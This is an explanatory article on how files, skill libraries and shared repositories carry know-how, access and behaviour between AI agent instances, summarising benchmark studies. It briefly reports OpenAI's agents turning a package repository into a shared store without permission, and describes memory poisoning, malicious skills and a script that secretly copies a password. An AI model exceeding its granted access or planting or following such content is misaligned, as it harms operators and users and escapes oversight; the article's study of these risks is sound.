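# How scripts, notes and shared repositories pass capabilities between AI agents

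## How a file written by one agent changes what another can do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or search the web, then chooses what to do next based on the results. The model itself only turns text into more text. Software called the scaffold carries out the model's commands, returns the results to it and repeats this cycle until the task ends. An agent instance is one such run from start to finish, with its own task and its own text to work from. Thousands of instances can run at once on the same model, and by default none has access to what the others are doing.

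When a run ends, the instance normally keeps nothing from it. The model's abilities come from its weights, which are numbers set during training that ordinary use doesn't change. What the instance learns during the run, such as which command failed or where the settings file is, exists only in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The next instance starts from the same weights without that text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described this problem on long projects in a post that VentureBeat reported: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

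Files can carry information between sessions because they are stored outside both the model's weights and its context window. An artifact is anything an agent writes that remains after the step that produced it, such as a script, a note or a software package. Some scaffolds deliberately keep artifacts and supply them to later sessions, which is called persistent memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh window, then loads files of instructions from the user and notes that Claude wrote for itself in earlier sessions. A skill is a more deliberate artifact, a reusable description of how to do a kind of task, written as instructions, code or both.

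A shared store is any place that more than one instance can read and at least one can write to, even if nobody intended it for sharing. In 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a package repository, the server from which programs download software packages, into a shared store.

### From writing to acting

In a hypothetical case, an agent has to add a feature to a program but cannot build it (compile its source code into something that runs). After an hour of failed attempts, the agent works out that the build needs an older version of one library. It writes a twelve-line script that installs the older version, points the compiler to it and restarts the build. The next day, another instance with a different task in the same project hits the same problem, runs the script and is working within a minute.

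Before a script written by one agent can change what another can do, it has to be written, stored, found, loaded and acted on. This process seems to help most with setup problems. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 528 matched sets of runs. They classified 5.3% of the runs without any stored experience as environment or tooling failures, and 0.2% of the runs with skills distilled from earlier runs.

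The writing agent may save nothing, blame the wrong library, or include a folder path that exists only on its own machine. It may also learn from the wrong runs. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex agent solved 59% of a set of command-line tasks with no skill, 75% with skills distilled only from successful runs, and 52% with skills distilled only from failed runs.

Agents often work in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can read, write and reach. If the operator deletes the sandbox after the run, any script saved only there is deleted too. Files that are kept may still be unavailable to agents on other machines. For example, the notes Claude Code keeps for itself stay on one machine.

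An agent will easily notice a single script in a project folder, but in a library of hundreds it has to choose from short descriptions. In the format described in Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, Claude starts with only each skill's name and description in its context window and matches the user's request against the description, so it will probably not use a build repair labelled "misc fixes". Jiang and colleagues tested an automatic search over such descriptions. Its top choice was right 88% of the time among 5 candidates and 77% among 100, but this fell to 53% when the 100 included many skills similar to the right one.

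An agent can use a note only if it is loaded into the context window, which may not have room for all of it. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of its memory index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that comes sooner. Anything past the limit stays on disk but isn't loaded into the next session. Agents can also load too much. As the library in Jiang and colleagues' experiment grew from 5 skills to 100, the proportion of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The success rate hardly changed (36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100), partly because the agents often did open the right skill among many others, and partly because a related skill could be some help.

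The second agent may decide that the script does not apply, or run it in a project where the older library breaks something else. Jiang and colleagues found that the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10% of the runs with skills.

In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills, Zhang (2026) divides the reading agent's side of the process into exposure, retrieval, activation, use and outcome, and notes that an agent may repeat the sequence at every step of a long task. A file can also have an effect without going through every stage. A skill's name and description in the prompt can change what an agent does, even if the agent never opens the skill.

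### Know-how, access and behaviour

The build script gives the second agent know-how, in the form of a method or working code. The agent could perhaps have found the repair itself in another hour, but the file spares it the search. Know-how of this kind is mostly procedural. When Jiang and colleagues classified how skills affected the runs, they attributed 65.7% of cases to the skill providing a usable order of steps, tools or checks, and only 4.5% to it providing a fact the agent lacked.

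Now suppose the script also contains the password to a private server that hosts the older library. The second instance can then reach a machine that it could not reach before, almost regardless of its own ability. The server's owner can end this access by changing the password, which makes it useless in every copy of the script at once, but know-how such as a working method stays useful in every copy that survives.

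A skill file can help give an agent access without containing a password. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Harnessing Agent Skills* that naming a tool in a skill's text doesn't grant permission to use it, since the host software decides that. But some hosts consider declarations in the skill file when deciding. In one example from Claude Code, a skill for saving changes to a project pre-approves three commands of the version-control program git for the current turn. An image-conversion skill for GitHub's Copilot can pre-approve the whole command shell, which is much more access than one conversion script needs.

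The third thing a file can pass on is behaviour, meaning an instruction, a goal or a habit. If the script includes the comment "skip the tests, they are slow", the next agent may skip tests for the rest of its work. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill whose last step was to commit the changes and document them. The agent with the skill stopped after that step, while the agent without it went on to do validation work that the task's tests depended on. This was a single task, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

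Someone can also plant such content deliberately. Memory poisoning means placing harmful or false content in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. Anthropic advises users to treat adding a skill like installing software, because a malicious skill can direct Claude to use tools in ways unrelated to its stated purpose. The second agent in the example may struggle to tell whether the script is a useful repair, an attack or both, unless somebody kept its provenance (the record of who or what made it, from which inputs, and how it changed).

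### Code and notes

An agent can run code without understanding it. When a skill in Anthropic's format includes a script, Claude runs it through the command shell, and only the output enters the context window. The twelve-line build repair would therefore work even if the second agent never read it and could not have written it. But an agent that hadn't read the script would also miss an extra line that copied the password somewhere else. Scripts don't adapt either, so if the project switches to a different installer, the old commands will fail or do the wrong thing.

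An agent that reads a note such as "the build needs version 2 of the library" has to work out how to act on it. A capable agent can apply the note to the new installer, but it can also misread or ignore it. How much agents rely on notes is not fully settled. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the stored experience of several agent systems. Blanking or replacing the full records of earlier runs hurt performance on most tasks, while garbling the condensed lessons usually changed little. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that condensed skills beat longer workflow records from the same runs by about 6 points.

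These results can be reconciled. Many of the condensed lessons that Zhao and colleagues examined were vague rules of thumb, while the skills in the other study were step-by-step procedures. Agents may ignore lessons because they are vague, more than because they are short. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, found that text skills transferred better than code on average. The two formats overlap, however, since an agent can read a script or copy a command out of a note.

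### Files and training

The older way to give a model a new ability is to train it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates memory in a model's parameters, or weights, from memory that agents hold as text. A developer who wanted better build repairs could collect thousands of examples and adjust the weights until the model produced such repairs more often. Every instance of that model would then have the change, without having to find or load anything.

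A file takes effect as soon as it is in place, but only for the instances that load it, and anyone can read, edit or delete it. It can also carry skills from one model to another. Jiang and colleagues built skills from runs of OpenAI's Codex and gave them to agents running on a Google model, a transfer that does not require access to either company's weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a change in the task, because project notes and stored procedures give the same model an easier version of the problem.

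That also suggests a limit, because the agent reading a file still has to do whatever the file leaves undone. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, skills nearly eliminated setup failures, but errors in an algorithm's logic fell only from 8.3% to 7.4% of runs. Because files can prevent some failures, a test of the model alone can understate what an instance will manage with a large store of useful files.

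### Transfer gain

The size of the effect needs a definition. Transfer gain is an agent's success rate with an artifact or store, minus its success rate on the same tasks without it:

transfer gain = (success rate with the store) − (success rate without it)

In an invented example, an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks without the store and 55 with it. The net gain of 15 percentage points could mean that the store helped the agent solve 15 tasks it had failed without it and caused no new failures, or that it helped with 25 and caused 10 new failures. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the store would want to know which.

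Measuring the effect of a store requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. The model must be the same because a stronger one would solve more tasks anyway. Comparing the tasks where an agent looked something up with the tasks where it did not can give the wrong answer. In *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 14.2 points higher on mathematics problems where it had retrieved a skill than on those where it had not. But it scored 39.4 points lower than in its own runs on those same problems with the skills switched off. The model had chosen when to search, so the two groups of problems were different to begin with.

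Writing, searching and reading files all use computation that the agent could have spent on the task. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, compared three memory and skill modules with a plain agent that got 15 steps per task instead of 10. On a benchmark of website tasks, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent solved 44.8%. The best module reached 41.0% and processed nearly 50% more text. The budgets were only approximately matched, and the plain agent also benefited from some automatic trimming of web pages. Zhang fairly points out that a comparison without equal budgets is still valid, but it answers a different question: whether to switch the store on, given the extra computation it uses. It cannot show that the stored content helped more than an equal amount of extra computation would have.

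Chance also affects the results, since the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If two sets of independent runs each have a 50% chance of solving every task, about a quarter of the tasks will go from solved to failed with no real difference between the sets. If the 100 tasks in the invented example are a random sample, with one independent run per task on each side, the 15-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 29 points.

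Even a solid gain doesn't show that the agent used the file. Xia and colleagues point out that a log of an agent opening a document is evidence that the agent loaded it, but not that the agent followed it. Cho and Park looked at cases where two models had solved a problem without skills but failed it after retrieving a skill. Most often, the final answer showed no clear sign of the retrieved text.

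Counting only the runs in which the agent opened the file can also mislead, as a counterexample from Zhang shows. Suppose the file is useless and each run has a 50% chance of success, but the agent happens to open the file only in runs that are going to succeed. Those runs all succeed, while half of the separate control runs on the same tasks do, so the file appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points.

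A better test is to change only the file's content. Zhao and colleagues did this with a web agent whose only stored experience was condensed notes. The agent's success fell on all four groups of tasks when they removed the notes, but fell little or not at all when they replaced the notes with strings of meaningless symbols.

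## Skills an agent writes for its own later tasks

The simplest store has only one writer, an agent that saves skills as it works through a series of tasks and retrieves some of them for later tasks.

### Voyager's library of Minecraft code

An early version of this ran in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into better tools. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose its own tasks, such as making a stone shovel, and write a program for each. The scaffold ran the program and returned any programming errors and the game's messages (for example, that the player was two planks short), and GPT-4 revised the code. GPT-4, given a separate prompt, then judged from the player's state whether the task was complete. If it was, the scaffold added the program to the library. If the agent had not completed the task after four rounds,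 it moved on to another.

The scaffold stored each program under an embedding of its short description, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. For a new task, the agent drafted a rough plan, added the latest feedback from the game and retrieved the five programs whose descriptions were closest in meaning to this text. New programs could call old ones. Without the completion check, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. The check also decided when the agent moved on to the next task, so the drop doesn't measure only the quality of the library.

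Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library mostly saved time: the average number of prompting rounds fell from between 26 and 36, depending on the task, to between 18 and 21. The researchers also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different scaffold running on the same model. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 with the library. The programs therefore helped an agent that hadn't written them somewhat, but Voyager's cycle of running, checking and revising code helped far more.

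Voyager's programs all ran in one game with one fixed set of commands. Later researchers moved to office software, websites and data analysis, and many stored written notes instead of code. Some also stopped requiring that work be confirmed before it entered the library. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, agents saved skills whether or not they had solved the task, and 75% to 83% of the skills came from failed tasks.

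### Whole tasks and subtasks

Feng and colleagues built two agents to test how much work a single skill should cover. The whole-task agent works in one continuous loop and writes one skill when the task ends. In the subtask agent, a planner chooses the next step, such as logging in to a shop, then an executor carries it out and a summarizer condenses what happened. The agent writes one skill before the planner chooses again. The researchers ran each agent under three conditions: without a skill library, with skills stored as text notes, and with skills stored as Python functions.

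They tested eleven models on 417 tasks in simulated everyday apps (the AppWorld benchmark), 300 office-document tasks (OfficeBench) and 92 data-analysis tasks (KramaBench). These are the average success rates, in percent:

| Agent | Benchmark | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task | AppWorld | 10.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Whole-task | OfficeBench | 27.0 | 25.3 | 19.6 |
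| Whole-task | KramaBench | 29.0 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Whole-task | All three | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtask | AppWorld | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| Subtask | OfficeBench | 26.3 | 29.7 | 27.7 |
| Subtask | KramaBench | 33.3 | 33.7 | 31.9 |
| Subtask | All three | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and 4.1 points when written as code. Subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 points as code. Splitting up the work helped more than the skills did. Without a library, the subtask agent already scored 2.7 points higher than the whole-task agent, although it also processed 1.2 to 2.2 times as much text. Because of these differences, the researchers compared each agent with itself, with and without a library. When they reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order, all four effects had the same direction and roughly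 the same size.

Some effects were much larger than the averages suggest. Seven of the eleven models solved fewer than 2% of the AppWorld tasks as whole-task agents without skills, so skills could not lower their scores by much. Whole-task skills cut the AppWorld success rate of Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, by far the strongest of the eleven, from 68.1% to 58.0% as text and to 52.3% as code. Subtask skills raised it from 68.3% to 72.4% as text and to 77.5% as code. On KramaBench, though, subtask skills in either format left the model slightly below the 75.2% it reached without any.

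The worst case was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With whole-task code skills, its success rate on AppWorld fell from 27.3% to 1.0%. In 69% of tasks, the agent stopped within two steps because it called a retrieved function once and treated the task as done, even though the prompt had warned it not to call stored functions blindly. With subtask code skills, it stopped that early in only 0.2% of tasks.

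Some models gained from whole-task skills, mostly where they had been scoring very low. With text notes, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on AppWorld rose from 7.4% to 18.0%.

To separate the effect of the skills from that of the agent using them, Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent the subtask agent's library, on two of the models. It scored 9.9 points higher on average than with its own skills. Compared with using no library, it scored 12.4 points higher on AppWorld and about the same on the other two benchmarks. Part of the 9.9-point gain comes from the collapse of GPT-OSS-120B, which lowered the average score with the agent's own skills. The AppWorld gain is stronger evidence that the subtask agent's skills helped, because it is measured against using no skills.

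### Ordering weightlifting benches

One AppWorld task asks the agent to order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon shopping cart. Feng and colleagues published the skills that Qwen3-235B wrote after attempting it.

The whole-task agent wrote one long note that covers the work from finding the password to placing the order. It includes useful warnings, such as that the login function expects a field called "username", not "email". The code version of the same work is one function with "weightlifting bench" as its default search term. A later agent that called the function without changing that term would look for benches again and get an error if the cart held none.

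The subtask agent wrote three notes: one on logging in to any app with stored credentials, one on removing unwanted items from a cart, and one on finishing the order. If a later task is to make a playlist in a music app, the scaffold compares the wording of the task or subtask with every stored description and adds up to five sufficiently similar skills to the prompt. The login note has a good chance of being included, and could help the agent avoid repeating its mistake with "username". Most of the long ordering note would be irrelevant. If the agent then writes a second note about logging in and the two descriptions are similar enough, the scaffold merges them, replacing the procedure and adding any new warnings.

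The third note's description is about placing an order, but its procedure contains only the call that ends the task. An agent that followed it literally would finish without ordering anything. The search can't detect this mismatch because it compares only descriptions, and the scaffold doesn't test notes before storing them.

### Text, code and how widely a skill applies

Text skills beat code skills by an average of 2.9 points for the whole-task agent and 1.4 for the subtask agent. But the two formats were almost level for the subtask agent on AppWorld, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did better with subtask code than subtask text on both AppWorld and OfficeBench. A model's success without skills didn't predict which format would suit it. The scaffold was better at matching code skills than text skills to the tasks they came from, so search doesn't explain text's advantage.

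Feng and colleagues' explanation is that a reusable skill has to fit some real task closely while staying relevant to many others. They measure both properties with the similarity c_j between a skill and each task j of the N tasks in a benchmark:

specificity = probability that the largest c_j is at least the similarity between two random tasks

abstractness = exp(H(softmax(c / 0.1))) / N

utility = specificity × abstractness

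The softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to one, and H is their entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. Abstractness is therefore 1 for a skill equally relevant to every task and close to 1/N for a skill relevant to only one. A vague tip can score high on abstractness but low on specificity, while a detailed record of one order tends to do the opposite. Subtask skills scored higher on utility than whole-task skills in almost every comparison, and text scored higher than code throughout.

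The agent succeeded more often on tasks for which it retrieved higher-scoring skills. For the subtask agent, the success rate rose from 22.8% in the lowest-scoring group to 31.0% in the highest. Some of that may reflect differences between benchmarks, because KramaBench had both the highest success rates and the highest-scoring skills. A better test split each library at its median score and reran the same tasks with one half at a time. The higher-scoring half did better in all six comparisons, by as much as 5.2 points for whole-task skills but only 0.9 to 2.5 points for subtask skills, where the margins of error overlapped widely. The score looks more useful for removing bad whole-task skills than for ranking subtask skills.

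### A new task, model or job

The agents in that study kept the same model and the same general kind of work throughout. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark for testing what happens when those change. It has 382 workplace tasks from six technology jobs, and 22 skills, such as handling PDFs or querying databases. Each task comes with its skills already assigned, which isolates the quality of the skills but leaves out errors an agent might make in finding them.

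In the simplest test, models had one attempt at each task, with or without a skill that a person or a model had written in advance. The skills raised the share of fully solved tasks by an average of 2.8 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the average uses whichever version of the skills scored higher for each model.

The researchers then let five systems revise skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations based on practice runs. After practice on a single task, scores on unseen tasks barely changed on average. One system, EvoSkill, gained 14.9 points on its practice tasks but lost 2.7 on the unseen ones. After practice on five tasks, scores on unseen tasks rose by an average of 4.9 points, but most of that came from one system, Hermes, which gained 18.0. Varied practice seems to help, though not for every system, since EvoSkill still lost 3.9 points on unseen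 tasks.

Skills revised for one job lowered scores when used in another. A PDF skill that the researchers had revised on project managers' tasks raised scores on other project managers' tasks by 11.7 points, and a version revised for data scientists raised scores on their tasks by 6.2. When the researchers swapped the two versions, each lowered scores by between 4.8 and 7.5 points. Project managers mostly needed summaries from their PDFs, while data scientists needed to extract data, so instructions that helped with one job were a distraction in the other. The test covered only one skill and two jobs, so it illustrates the problem well but gives a poor estimate of how often it happens.

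Skills can remain useful when a different model uses them. In AFTER, skills drawn from several models' runs reached 73.1% on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills drawn from a single model's runs. The mixed set included runs from all the models in the comparison, so the result may not apply to a model that contributed none.

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in five kinds of work. Each model received skills that five different models had written from its own earlier runs. About 75% of the combinations scored higher than the model did without skills, and about 25% scored lower. In simulated household tasks, 47% scored lower.

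The two studies disagree about which models' runs produce better skills. Belikova and colleagues found that weaker models' runs produced more transferable skills, and suggested that imperfect runs contain useful lessons. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with spreadsheets. A skill built from the runs of GPT-5.4, the strongest model on those tasks without skills, helped all six models, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while one built from the weakest model's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. They also varied the share of successful runs. Using only failed runs always gave the worst skills, but the best mix of successes and failures depended on the kind of work. The content of the runs may matter more than the strength of the model that produced them.

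Other experiments also give mixed results on whether agents benefit from writing their own skills. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills, and 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with curated skills. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), self-written skills improved the scores of all three agents, with the best rising from 46.95% to 53.42%. Those agents wrote skills from their own attempts at 75 tasks and then repeated the same tasks, which is much easier than applying skills to new ones.

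### When an honest skill does harm

The harmful skills in these libraries were written to help, not planted to cause damage. One way they do harm is by being retrieved for the wrong task. Feng and colleagues argue that this is the main problem with whole-task skills, which then add irrelevant text that distracts the model. Their own check of the search found that between 76% and 88% of skills would be retrieved for the task they came from, but this is little evidence of whether a skill suits a later task with similar wording. Jiang and colleagues found that their search often failed when the library held many similar skills, and that even the right skill didn't guarantee success.

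Excessive detail is the best-documented cause of skills failing on new tasks. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, compared six ways of writing skills on six benchmarks, which produced 36 skills. Of these, 21 improved success on the practice tasks, but only 5 of the 21 kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, while 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent did worse on new tasks than it did without a skill. Each benchmark had only 17 to 40 test tasks, so some of those 10 results were probably due to chance.

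In an example from Piao and colleagues, a skill for biomedical data tasks included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one. After several revisions, the instruction was to always create one. Success on the practice tasks rose by 5 points, but success on new tasks fell by 5. An earlier revision, which added general checks on files and table sizes, had raised success on new tasks by 10 points. According to the researchers, the harmful rules were those that specified a particular column, file or output. In their alternative method, the agent keeps only a general guide to writing skills. It writes a new skill for each task and then discards it. This method scored highest on all six benchmarks, but it also allowed the agent to check its work and retry once, which the other methods did not.

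Removing detail does not always improve a skill. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote expert skills without feedback from tasks, and performance declined. The rewrites first lost the items the model would not have written by itself, which are what make an expert's skill worth loading. Marking those items in the original skill, without changing its wording, and asking the agent to carry them into its plan raised the pass rate by 4.8 points.

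Bad skills are hard to spot by reading them. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the more effective of two skills from the text alone, it was right 46.4% of the time. When the real difference was at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it usually preferred the worse skill. Piao and colleagues got better results with a newer model and a list of specific questions, such as whether the skill hard-coded details of particular tasks. The model's ranking matched the test results in 86% of pairs. But it was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit, so anyone maintaining a library still has to test changes by running the skills.

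Researchers have studied outdated assumptions less, and none of these experiments followed a library for months while the software around it changed. Changing the model can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues found that some spreadsheet skills led the small Qwen3.5-9B towards complicated procedures that it could not carry out reliably.

Old facts could also survive under Feng and colleagues' rules for maintaining a library. Merging two notes replaces the procedure but keeps the old warnings, so if an app's login field changed from "username" to "email", the merged note could contain both names. For code, the scaffold discards a new function with a new name if its description is too similar to that of an existing function. It deletes an old function that fails to load or that depends on a deleted one, but an old function that loads and does the wrong thing can stay while the scaffold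 discards its replacement as a duplicate.

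## Libraries shared by a population of agents

When several agents write to one library, each can draw on more experience than it could gather alone, and a new agent can use all of it from its first task. But the agent that reads a file may run on a different model or have a different job from the agent that wrote it. Researchers have built such libraries on purpose, unlike the package repository that OpenAI's agents turned into a shared store without permission.

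*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a library with dozens of different models as writers and readers. In psychology, "transactive memory" means that members of a group each remember different things and rely on shared ways of finding what the others know.

### What the repository stores

The repository holds step-by-step records of what agents did, rather than skills distilled from those records. Each step pairs an observation (text describing what the agent can see) with the action the agent took next. The records come from two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebArena. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it somewhere. WebArena contains working imitations of websites such as shops and forums.

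Only successful runs go into the repository. The software cuts each run into overlapping pieces, one for every step t, and stores each piece as a key to search by and a value to show the reader:

key(t) = embedding of the task, steps t−5 to t−1, and the observation at step t

value(t) = steps t to t+4

Each record's key describes the situation an agent was in, and its value contains what that agent did next. Suppose an agent has to heat an apple and is standing at a closed microwave. The search could find a record from another agent that stood there with a potato, and show the five steps it took next. An agent can therefore get help in the middle of a task, when a general plan might no longer be much use.

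### How a reader finds a record

At every step, the reader's model gets a separate prompt to check whether the record it already has still fits the situation. If it doesn't, the software searches for the 20 keys most similar to the current situation. A ranking model then picks one of the 20. The scaffold adds that record to the reader's prompt, but the reader still chooses its own next action.

The ranking model is there because a similar record isn't always helpful. To measure helpfulness for training, Kim and colleagues first had an agent attempt a training task without the repository. They then went back to a random step of that attempt and had the agent continue from there several times, each time with a different record from the search results. Each record's label was the new attempt's score minus the original attempt's score. The ranking model learned to predict these labels from 44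 features, including the record's length, its overlap with the reader's situation and the writer's scores on public benchmarks.

There were 3,550 labels for ALFWorld but only 290 for WebArena. Each label also comes from comparing just two attempts, so many must reflect chance.

### What the readers gained

The readers were 34 language models, ranging from Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The same models wrote for the repository, along with a few other sources that the researchers used to fill it at the start. No record came from a test task, although a test task could involve a similar room or the same website. These are the averages across the readers, with three alternative ranking models:

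| Method | ALFWorld success (%) | ALFWorld steps | WebArena success (%) | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repository | 47.1 | 11.8 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Similarity search only | 55.1 | 11.2 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| Ranking by a small neural network | 58.6 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 19.9 |
| Ranking by LambdaMART | 57.2 | 10.8 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Ranking by SVMRank | 64.3 | 10.3 | 20.5 | 20.3 |

The best transfer gain was 17.2 percentage points on ALFWorld and about two points on WebArena, where it amounted to two more tasks out of 88.

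Kim and colleagues also counted the text processed per solved task for two of the models. With similarity search alone, the count fell by 28% to 34% on ALFWorld and by 11% to 34% on WebArena. These figures probably overstate the reduction, because the count covers the calls that generate actions but apparently not the extra call at each step to decide whether to search. It also leaves out the processing needed to produce the records.

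Records of other kinds of chore also helped. On ALFWorld, the success rate was 59.9% when the search could return only records from other task types, 63.1% with only records of the same type, and 64.6% with all records. The type of task mattered more on WebArena, where the corresponding rates on a subset of 47 tasks were 19.1%, 27.7% and 29.8%.

An agent can benefit far more from a repository that includes records of the exact task it faces. In a separate test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the normal repository raised WebArena success from 16.6% to 20.0%, and adding records of the test tasks raised it to 40.4%. A shared library can therefore look very effective on a benchmark that repeats its tasks.

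### Weaker and stronger models

Kim and colleagues tested whether weaker agents gained from stronger ones. They compared each writer's score on a public index of model ability with each reader's, then measured how much better the reader did on tasks where it had retrieved that writer's records than it did on average without the repository.

On ALFWorld, the difference in ability between writer and reader had almost no correlation with the reader's gain. The correlation was 0.04 with similarity search and 0.09 with the best ranking model, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Readers gained from both stronger and weaker writers, but many pairs showed no gain. The reader did better in 51% of pairs with similarity search and in 61% with the best ranking model.

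This evidence is weaker than it looks. The reader's average without the repository covers all its tasks, while its score with a given writer covers only the tasks where that writer's records came up. A writer whose records came up mostly on easy chores would look helpful even if the records made no difference. Cho and Park's comparison of problems with and without a retrieved skill has the same problem. The samples were also small, because the researchers divided the tasks among the models. Each reader attempted only about 40 ALFWorld tasks over five runs, and these had to cover all the writers, so a moderate advantage for strong writers could easily have gone unnoticed.

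Some of the gain attributed to a population of agents may come from one specialist program's good demonstrations. About 78% of the ALFWorld entries in the repository came from a small program that the benchmark's creators had trained specifically on these chores. Two language models supplied another 21%, and the remaining 31 writers only 1.4%. Readers used a much broader mix, taking 32% of their records from those 31 writers, but 35% still came from the specialist program. Because such a program has little general ability, it would also help explain why a writer's general ability predicted so little.

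### Functions that other agents can call the next day

In *OpenKAGE*, by Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), agents share working code. Three agents play Minecraft for 30 game days, each in its own copy of the same world, and nobody assigns them tasks. Like Voyager, they act by writing short programs. At the end of each day, the game pauses while every agent reviews what it did. Each agent keeps its memories of places and events private but shares written lessons and reusable functions. Every two days, a language model merges the lessons into a common collection. The whole group can use the functions the next morning, with their code unchanged.

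The agent that writes a function is mostly responsible for checking it before sharing it. The instructions tell the agent to submit only code that ran successfully that day and achieved its purpose, and to make it work with different inputs instead of one fixed location or item. The software checks that the function's name matches the way other agents will call it and that no other function in the group has the same name. Nobody tests the function again, and an agent can combine several pieces of working code into one function that has never run as a whole.

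Most of the quality control comes later. The software counts how often each function finishes or stops with an error across all agents' calls, and every night it sends the counts and error messages to the function's author. Only the author can revise or withdraw the function. The nightly reports catch code that crashes, but a function that runs without errors and does the wrong thing will build up a good record.

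The agents often used each other's code. Across four models, 62% to 65% of calls were to a function written by another agent. In one run, an agent named Carol wrote a function on day 2 for digging a staircase to the surface. All three agents were using it from day 3, and by day 30 the other two had called it 81 times. With the default model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each agent could call about 132 functions by day 30 and had written about 44 of them itself. Functions written by other agents failed about as often as an agent's own (5.6% of calls against 6.9% with the default model).

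It is less clear whether sharing made the agents better at the game. Yuan and colleagues ran ten groups with sharing and ten in which agents could use only their own notes and functions. With sharing, 6 of 30 agents obtained obsidian, a rock needed to build a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether, and 4 entered the Nether. Without sharing, 2 obtained obsidian and 1 entered the Nether. Because agents in the same group aren't independent, it makes more sense to compare groups. At least one agent obtained obsidian in 4 of the 10 groups with sharing and 2 of the 10 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Other results were close. 24 agents with sharing and 21 without obtained diamond tools, and the average number of deaths was 16.2 with sharing and 17.4 without.

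How a group organizes its lessons may matter as much as whether it shares them. In another ten groups, the agents shared functions as usual, but the software added their lessons to the common collection word for word, without merging them. None of those 30 agents obtained obsidian, and only 14 made diamond tools, fewer than with no sharing. The researchers suspect that repeated accounts of the same failure crowded out the useful rule. This comparison is also noisy, but it doesn't support the idea that sharing more text is always better.

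Yuan and colleagues also gave one DeepSeek group's lessons and functions to new groups running on a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash. These groups averaged 19.7 deaths per agent, compared with 25.7 in groups that started from nothing, and 7 of 9 agents found diamonds, compared with 3 of 9. Some of the improvement may have come from knowledge of the terrain, which was the same in all the worlds. Agents had instructions to leave coordinates out of shared lessons, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

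### Pooled sessions and research reports

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter admission rule. The system collects the sessions of many users' agents and groups them by the skills the agents used. Each night, another agent compares the successes with the failures and proposes new or revised skills. The system then runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, and a model compares the outcomes. Users get the new version only if it did better.

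In a six-day trial with eight simulated users, scores rose in all four reported task categories. On social tasks, such as summarizing messages, they rose from 54.0% to 60.3%. But the trial had no comparison with users who didn't share their skills, and each reported score is the best result so far, so it can't fall. Two of the increases look like luck, because they came after nights when the system added no skills and only retested the existing ones. One raised the search score from 30.0% to 34.6%, and the other raised the safety score from 24% to 32%, which was the entire gain in that category.

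In *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), teams of agents called "laboratories" share whole research reports. Each laboratory reads earlier work, runs experiments and writes up the results. The researchers asked one laboratory to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini to solve a set of 500 mathematics problems. After 40 reports, its best method had raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the laboratory couldn't read earlier reports from the shared server, accuracy stopped improving at 73.4% to 73.8%. Those reports were the laboratory's own, so this test shows the value of memory more than of transfer between agents.

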